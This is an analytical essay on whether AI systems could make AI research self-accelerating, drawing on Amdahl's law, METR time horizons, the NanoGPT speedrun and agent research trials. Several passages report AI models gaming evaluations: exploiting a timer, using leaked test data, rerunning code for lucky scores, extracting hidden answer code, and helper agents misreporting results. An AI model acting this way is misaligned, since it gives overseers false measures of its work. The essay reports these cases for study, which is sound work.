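AI 2027 estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times as fast. For a 30-fold gain in coding alone to produce that speedup, coding would have to take up about 83% of the research cycle. The share could be smaller if the AI also improved the other work, for instance through reasonable research taste, but then coding would explain only part of the speedup.

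Newman's criticism in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* centres on the law. By the forecasters' median estimates, people working without AI or additional compute would need more than a century to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. AI 2027 shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI speeds research up 5-fold at first, then 25-fold, 250-fold and finally 2,000-fold. Newman argued that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every research activity. If AI could not speed up ten minor activities that together made up 1% of the work, research could never become more than 100 times as fast.

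The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if implementation took half of researchers' time and the AI did nothing to speed it up. This is a good reply to the claim that every activity must become faster, since getting more from each experiment also counts as progress. But it concerns an AI with exceptional research taste, so it does little to defend the claimed effect of superhuman coding.

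Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead replied to Newman that the later milestones in AI 2027 refer to AI that beats people at every research activity, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. Even if such an AI were only as good as a person at Newman's ten activities, it could do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the ceiling from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. Newman accepted the point about definitions and, in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He added that the milestones might take longer to reach under such broad definitions.

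This answer works less well for the superhuman coder milestone, because its definition covers only engineering. A company could automate all its engineering and still have to wait for everything else. Greenblatt granted that Newman's objection applies to this milestone, though he was not sure it would change the overall forecast much.

Amdahl's law affects whether the acceleration could sustain itself, as well as the size of the jump. With coding at 40% of the original cycle, a 1% gain in coding speed at first makes the cycle 0.4% faster. Once coding is 4 times as fast, another 1% adds only 0.14%, and at 30 times it adds 0.02%. Suppose, generously, that λ is four times β, that coding speed rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and that nothing else about the AI improves. The feedback strength would then be 1.6 at first, about 0.6 when coding is 4 times as fast, and 0.09 at 30 times.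 A loop that ran on coding alone could accelerate for a while, but the acceleration would stop as coding took up less of the cycle.

This calculation treats coding as separable from other abilities, and Lifland doubts that it is. In the discussion with Newman, he pointed out that months-long coding projects tend to be vague and to lack intermediate results that a computer can check. An AI able to handle them would need planning and judgement that should also help with other work that is hard to check, so he expects that work to be automated not long after coding is fully automated. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder would be close to general intelligence. If so, superhuman coding might coincide with self-sustaining acceleration without being its main cause.

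### How much code AI writes, and how much it helps

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once models could work alone for longer. thezvi's *AI #190* reports that the volume of code was still rising exponentially in October and that, to cope, Anthropic had built its own replacement for GitHub, the service many companies use to store and review code.

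Writing 80% of the code doesn't mean that Claude does 80% of the engineering. Engineers direct and review its work, and they may spend as much effort on the remaining 20% of the code as they once did on all of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines regardless of their value. The company's examples are more persuasive in one respect, because they include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the fixes don't amount to four years of progress, because they would never have been worth that much of an engineer's time.

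Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, so the trend is more informative than the exact level. Many staff thought Claude's code had become as good as human code, though not all agreed.

Measured productivity gains are much smaller than the growth in code. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found that developers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these results were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Workers in a later METR survey reported gains of up to about twofold, while Anthropic's researchers reported fourfold gains. Greenblatt privately estimated a 1.7-fold gain for AI research labour as a whole. The differences partly reflect the models used and the kinds of work,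 but the highest figures are also self-estimates by employees of the company that makes the tool.

Human review probably explains part of the gap between code and useful output. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, covered by Ars Technica in October, which found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because reviewing the code absorbed the gains. Anthropic warned of the same bottleneck in June, when it was already using an automated Claude reviewer to check every change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's Claude website. That is a substantial help, since engineers had missed all of these bugs.

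Review takes less effort when a computer can judge the result. An AI rewriting a program in another programming language can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, run the tests, fix whatever fails and repeat, so it can make many mistakes and still finish. Success on such projects is therefore weak evidence of skill at writing research code, where an experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Lifland and Jurkovic treated this difference as a separate gap and asked how long AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, to go from month-long projects with clear instructions and tests to similar projects with only a vague description. Jurkovic's median was 3 months and Lifland's was 6, but the outside forecasters expected 18.

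### Coding and the pace of research

The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR is consistent with the 1.9-fold rise in the rate at which the company's models improve. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up about half of the research cycle twelvefold would make the whole cycle 1.9 times as fast. The twelvefold figure is too informal for this match to prove much, but the calculation shows how staff could honestly report large gains in their own work while the company's rate of progress only roughly doubled.

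A doubling is still more than many informed people expected. thezvi notes that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result counts against the view that bottlenecks would cancel nearly all the benefit of AI coding. It doesn't show that coding caused the speed-up, because the same models also became better at running experiments and analysing results.

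Further progress could help separate these explanations. If the speed-up came mainly from coding, it should level off as the remaining human coding time approaches zero, even if models keep getting better at coding. If progress continues to speed up after that point, with compute and staff held fixed, something other than faster coding must be causing it.

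## Designing, running and debugging experiments

Another possible cause of faster progress is skill at experiments, which goes beyond writing code to a specification. It means designing a test that can answer a question, running it without help, noticing when a result comes from the set-up rather than the idea being tested, and finding the fault.

A researcher might want to know whether a model learns more when it sees difficult documents late in training. The code that rates and reorders the documents can meet its specification and pass its software tests even if the rating favours documents that resemble the test questions. To find this flaw, someone has to doubt the improvement and compare the favoured documents with the test questions. They then have to design a fairer rating. Judging whether document order was worth studying at all takes research taste.

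Much experimental work consists of improving a given score, such as the time a training run takes, and this is where AI has made its clearest progress. Every attempt returns a number, so a researcher can keep whatever helps without knowing why it works. Diagnosing an unexplained failure is different because a change that removes the symptom may leave the cause in place. If a training run becomes unstable after three days, for example, the cause might be bad data, a faulty chip or a rounding error.

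### Improving a given score

In early comparisons, AI did better than human engineers under short time limits and worse under long ones. RE-Bench (2024) found this when AI and human experts worked on the same seven research engineering problems, and PaperBench (2025) found it when they tried to reproduce published papers.

Anthropic's training-code task shows how quickly the models have improved since. The model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Since speed-ups multiply, 52 times is a little less than three successive fourfold gains. At the pace of the first gain, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to match this, but it would probably take longer because later gains are usually harder to find.

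The April result came from Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the model's system card, the model also completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the same card, reports that the model had reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. Yet only one of 18 employees in an internal survey thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it could after three months of work on the software around it.

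Some of the model's methods help explain the difference. In one test it exploited how the timer worked, and in another it used leaked test data. It also ran identical code about 160 times, looking for a lucky result. If random variation follows a normal distribution, the best of 160 identical runs will typically be more than two and a half standard deviations better than the average, even though the code hasn't improved.

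Noise misleads honest researchers too. Those who run each version of a program only once will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones. Suppose a program's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1%. With one run of each version, a useless change will appear to gain at least 1% about a quarter of the time, and a change that is really worth 1% will appear to do harm just as often. With eight runs of each version, each error happens about 2% of the time.

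Anthropic's staff met a version of this problem outside the tests. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, early users of Mythos Preview reported that it had independently made major research contributions, but closer inspection did not support these claims. The company attributed the recent gains it could identify to human research. METR's November investigation covers later models and attributes much more to AI, so Anthropic's April finding may no longer hold. The early reports are still a good reason to check claims of AI discoveries before counting them.

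### What a one per cent gain costs

Code that experts have refined for years is harder to improve than untuned code, which contains many easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest resembles real pretraining research closely enough that one of its inventions, a training method called Muon, is now used in much larger models.

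METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare what AI and people achieve for the same money. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per percentage point. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the model's estimates because they were too low for the six known records. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1% gain. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

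METR then let six models work on record 78, from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for five days of AI labour and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

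These are small contributions to a project that has taken an estimated $250,000 of human labour. At METR's rate, people could have achieved Opus 4.8's whole gain for about $3,750. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of this money. But cheaper experiments would hardly raise the horizon, because once the AI has stopped at 1.5%, a person catches up after spending $3,750, however little the AI spent.

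The human cost matters much more. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could find a 1% gain for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR's estimate omits the time contributors spent thinking and talking about the contest in general, and the work behind ideas they took from published papers, so the true human cost may well be higher.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the measured speed-up. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of the data loader, which it based on the timing of individual steps, but described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the rules. For example, one stopped updating part of the network when the model being trained was just short of the target, which saves time in the contest but is of little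 use for training other models.

METR measured only AI working alone, so the result is weak evidence of how much the same models help a human researcher. It is also already dated because, as The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric...*, the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses an analogy to explain why an AI that outperforms people for the first few thousand dollars of spending might fall behind later. A robot and a person pick apples from the same tree. The robot is quick and cheap, but it can't reach the higher branches. The apples are possible improvements, and a low apple is one that the AI can find.

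Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Spending on people is x_H and spending on AI is x_A, while r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds unpicked apples for a given amount of money. The share of apples still on the tree is then

h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The part before the plus sign covers the low apples, which both people and AI can pick. The part after it covers the high apples, which only people can pick. A company that spends only on AI will always leave at least a share 1 − h of the apples on the tree, however much it spends.

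Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1). The numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern seen on RE-Bench.

| Units of money spent | Apples picked by AI alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is just above 5 units. Spending another 5 units on the same AI adds almost nothing, because it has already done nearly everything it can. For the same reason, one AI agent might do as much as one engineer working for a week, while two agents would do much less than two engineers.

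An AI that stalls can still be worth using. In this example, the best way to spend 10 units is to put the first 1.8 into AI and the rest into people. Together they pick 71% of the apples, compared with 63% for people alone. But after the switch, people pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as before, so the AI gives progress a one-time boost without permanently speeding it up.

Progress also speeds up when a new AI model can reach improvements that its predecessor could not. Cunningham and Shetty extend their analysis to include this by making each generation's reach depend on the improvements already found. Suppose a new model reaches one metre higher than its predecessor. If the apples in that metre let the next model reach another 1.2 metres, and the same ratio holds for later models, the steps keep growing without human help. If they add only 0.6 metres, the following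 steps are 0.36 and 0.22 metres, and the total gain levels off at 2.5 metres, including the first metre.

Here the feedback condition depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current AI. That number could differ between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining, where testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive, will be relatively hard for AI to improve, and that prompts and the software around a model will be easier. Nobody has measured this well enough to say whether successive steps would grow or shrink.

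There is better evidence that AI agents can improve AI training by trying many changes and keeping those that help. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, left an agent to improve the training of a small model that he had already tuned by hand. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. He considered the gains real but the research not yet ground-breaking. Google's AlphaEvolve has made similar gains on a production system, speeding up an important part of the software for training Gemini models by 23%.

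METR's speedrun results fit Cunningham and Shetty's model less neatly. Older AI models soon stopped improving the code, but Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 kept finding gains after thousands of dollars of spending. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, so progress slowed sharply but did not stop. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out the help that AI gives to people, the limited supply of experiment compute, and the possibility that a deep human discovery makes new easy discoveries available. They present the self-improvement version only as a proof of concept.

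### Diagnosing failures

An agent looking for the cause of a failure has no score to follow, so success at optimisation is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis. There is some evidence that AI can find faults that people have overlooked. METR (2026) examined 77 speedrun records in April and found four that the contest credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. None of the four contained a deep idea, but neither did many recent human records. However, one agent, Station from Dualverse AI, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. It is unclear how much human direction the agent had, or how many failed attempts preceded the discovery.

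*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis as part of whole research projects. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas of language models and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tabular data has changed in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for renting chips, and access to the web. The AI could not look up the findings because they were not public, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded its work.

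The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. When four rented machines kept crashing, for instance, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. People had to patch the one remaining problem, a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

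The agents also caught some false results. In the project on tables, an experiment with a second model appeared to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge noticed each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or falsified anything to make their papers look better.

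### Questions without a given score

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents caught mistakes within their experiments but did not recognise how weak the experiments were. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, then discarded them after tests on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data. In the project on tables, the agent tried several ways to detect a change and, when these failed, concluded that there was no useful signal inside the model. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

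An agent that draws conclusions from too little evidence can accept a useless change, as GPT-5 did on the speedrun, or abandon a useful hypothesis. The second mistake may be harder to correct, because re-running a claimed improvement will expose the first, whereas an abandoned hypothesis may never be tested again.

More money would probably not have made the projects succeed. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on tables had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 left. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized their work, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

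To test whether the problem lay in Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. This time the agent found data that had really changed in character, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, and had little left for a larger test of the one it chose. The result again contained no new contribution.

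Two questions are too few to establish how often AI would fail, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team disclose that they already doubted runaway self-improvement was near. Still, the graders' complaints about data and reasoning are specific, and the agents' AI reviewers made many of the same ones. A stronger objection is that AI companies may rarely need this kind of research. If most progress comes from many small gains on known metrics, an agent that fails to write a good NeurIPS paper could still speed up the next model considerably.

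### When people design the tests

Opus 4.8 did much better in a trial where people had decided in advance how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result before trying again.

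The agents saw only their scores on three to five sets of test questions, not the questions themselves. A method that improved one score but made another worse gained nothing, and a separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues then measured the best methods on a test the agents had never optimised for. The methods improved all ten behaviours on that test and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

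For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, one AI run closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average.

The contest was very uneven because the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The trial does show that an agent can find useful methods when experiments are short and the scores are well designed. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that people contributed more by building the tests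 than by proposing methods.

The quality of those tests mattered a lot. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much as Mythos Preview had done.

In an experiment closer to self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data to correct all ten behaviours in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore do part of the work of preparing a stronger one. But this improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its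 research ability, so it does not by itself complete the feedback loop.

This kind of experimental skill could sustain the self-improvement loop only if the same method raised research ability and people supplied enough good scores for AI to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could advance rapidly at some kinds of optimisation while slow progress on other algorithmic improvements holds back the whole process. One reason to expect such a gap is that some improvements cost far more to test than others. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, whereas a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out whether a new pretraining method works in its largest models.

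## Reliability over tasks that take weeks

A research project can last for weeks, so some people see reliability as the missing ability. They argue that an AI with a small chance of error at each step can't run such a project alone, because the risk compounds. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

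Suppose a project consists of 40 one-hour steps, about a week of full-time work, and any uncorrected error ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the project only 45% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times). It completes a month-long project of 160 steps only 4% of the time. If the AI catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the success rate rises to 92% for the week-long project and 73% for the month-long one.

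Halving the share of errors that go uncorrected helps as much as halving the error rate, because the outcome depends on the product of the two. But repairs take time, and an error that the AI notices ten steps late may force it to redo all ten.

Long projects can also fail for reasons other than compounding errors. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, failed mainly because they drew conclusions too early, not because of technical faults.

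### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the public evidence on longer tasks comes from METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines the 50% horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person.

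The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. Research often needs still higher reliability, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

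METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have little or no background in them, like a new employee or contractor. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and METR acknowledges this limitation. The time horizons may therefore overstate reliability on projects where one mistake can waste an expensive training run.

### Constant and falling failure rates

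The calculation with 40 steps assumes that the AI is equally likely to fail in every hour. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fitted METR's early results well. It would make sense if a long task were a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T)

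T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI with a 98% chance of success each hour has a half-life of about 34 hours. In this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

The model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's estimate. It is also too optimistic about two earlier models whose METR scores appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong.

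| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 14 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

The falling rate in the table comes from an alternative proposed by Hamilton (2026), who lets the risk of failure change as the task goes on. The chance of success becomes

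2^(−(t/T)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's original model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer an agent works without failing. Hamilton estimated that κ is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The failure rate ten hours into a task is 40% of the rate after one hour if κ is 0.6, and 23% if κ is 0.37.

Every model had a κ below 1, which persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the falling rate makes AI look better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The next table shows the difference for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

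| Length of task | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.6, typical of AI | κ = 0.37, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 160 hours | below 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

AI is therefore more likely to complete projects that last weeks than a constant failure rate implies, though an AI with a 10-hour horizon would still fail most of them.

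The data can't establish the exact shape of the curve. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon roughly twenty times as long. The estimates for Opus 4.5 also conflict. Its 80% horizon implies a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, but Hamilton's fit to the full data gave it a κ like that of other models. Ord was puzzled by this and suggested that the results for any single model may be too noisy.

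κ is also hard to interpret because Hamilton infers the falling failure rate by comparing short tasks with long ones, not by observing when agents fail. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This mix of tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works, because the agents that get far into a task are mostly those given tasks they could already do.

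### Where the horizons stand

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised measurements of early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

The latest estimates are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper limit of its ability, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and only 5 of the 228 take people that long.

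Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours. If that figure doubled every four months, it would reach 160 hours, a month of full-time work, around the end of 2027. But the projection would apply only to tasks like METR's.

In June, METR (2026) had another problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores attempts that involved cheating.

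| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, though METR considers none of the estimates robust. If that estimate were accurate, the model could already complete some research projects that take weeks. METR used other evidence to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research.

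Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for unsupervised work, because a laboratory needs a method that works rather than a score that looks right. But this may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat.

METR has since turned to harder tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models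 remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

### Reliability on a laboratory's own tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to AI. Naam analysed the first set, which covered January to July 2026, and concluded that the 80% horizon had stayed near 15 minutes. Using OpenAI's November data, he now estimates about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about 9 minutes. Horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

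Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times newcomers, while someone who knows the project may finish up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could explain.

OpenAI's own summary sounds more encouraging. According to the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

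Both accounts can be right. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, they show how AI could improve quickly at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. An agent that fails a fifth of its 15-minute tasks needs supervision, even if it sometimes completes a day's work alone.

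According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to choose suitable tasks, and understate it if they now trust agents with harder ones.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch them and 25% of those to write code for running trained models. Monitoring may be easier because it is mostly a series of separate checks, so a poor decision in one hour need not affect the next. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Unnoticed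 errors like these ruin the project in the 40-step example.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's definition of an "automated research intern" includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days, but only if the tasks are well defined and people direct them. An AI can meet that definition and still be unable to run a project of the same length alone.

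### Memory and learning on the job

People may be more dependable than AI models over long periods partly because they learn as they work. After three weeks on a project, a researcher knows which parts of the code are fragile and which ideas have already failed. An AI model's training normally ends before it starts such work, so its weights stay the same. It can remember its earlier work only through the text in its context window and any notes it has kept, so it may repeat in the third week a mistake it made in the first.

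Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills during use. Some writers think it will take a breakthrough, and that AI agents will never be reliable over long projects without it. It could also strengthen the self-improvement loop directly, since every copy of a model could benefit from what one copy learned.

Hamilton's estimates offer some support. More capable models failed less often overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. If κ reflects learning during a task, models have not gained this ability as they became more capable overall. But κ may reflect the mix of possible and impossible tasks, and few of METR's tasks last long enough to test what an agent learns over weeks.

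A laboratory could also manage without continual learning. Agents can write down what they tried and why it failed, and the company can train its next model on records of earlier projects. If new models arrive as often as Anthropic's recent internal ones, lessons from one project might reach a new model within months. Notes work poorly when an agent doesn't recognise what is worth recording, and retraining comes too late to help the current project. Nobody has measured how much these methods improve reliability, so the case that self-sustaining progress requires continual learning remains weak.

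### Short pieces and parallel attempts

If a laboratory can divide a long project into short pieces, check each one and repeat those that fail, no single agent needs to work for weeks without failing. In the 40-step example, a perfect check after every hour and one fresh attempt after each failure would raise the success rate from 45% to 98%.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a real project of this kind. Contributors could test each improvement in minutes, so nobody had to work reliably for the contest's whole two years. OpenAI's researchers also spread work over many agents. In October they ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times that month, two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once.

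The benefit comes from the checks. Without them, dividing the work can make failure more likely. With a κ of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, one agent has a 20% chance of completing a 40-hour project. Four fresh agents that each do a quarter of it have a 6% chance of all succeeding, because each has to get through the early hours, when failure is most likely.

Repeated attempts also help less than the success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would almost certainly include a success. But suppose the tasks resemble those near GPT-5's horizon, so that the agent always succeeds at a third, never succeeds at another third, and has an even chance at the rest. Ten attempts at each task would then raise the overall success rate only from 50% to 67%. A project that needed four such tasks would succeed about 20% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

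When an agent gets stuck, a person has to step in. If each rescue takes half an hour and an agent needs one every 10 hours, one person can keep about 20 agents working. If agents need help only every 100 hours, the same person can manage 200. Greater reliability therefore lets a fixed staff oversee more work, with no sudden change when agents can work for a week or a month without help. Progress could become self-sustaining while people still rescue agents, if improvements in the AI reduce the need for rescues fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

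Some research is much harder to divide into short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas its typical long task is debugging a complex system. Each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so a new agent would have to reconstruct that history.

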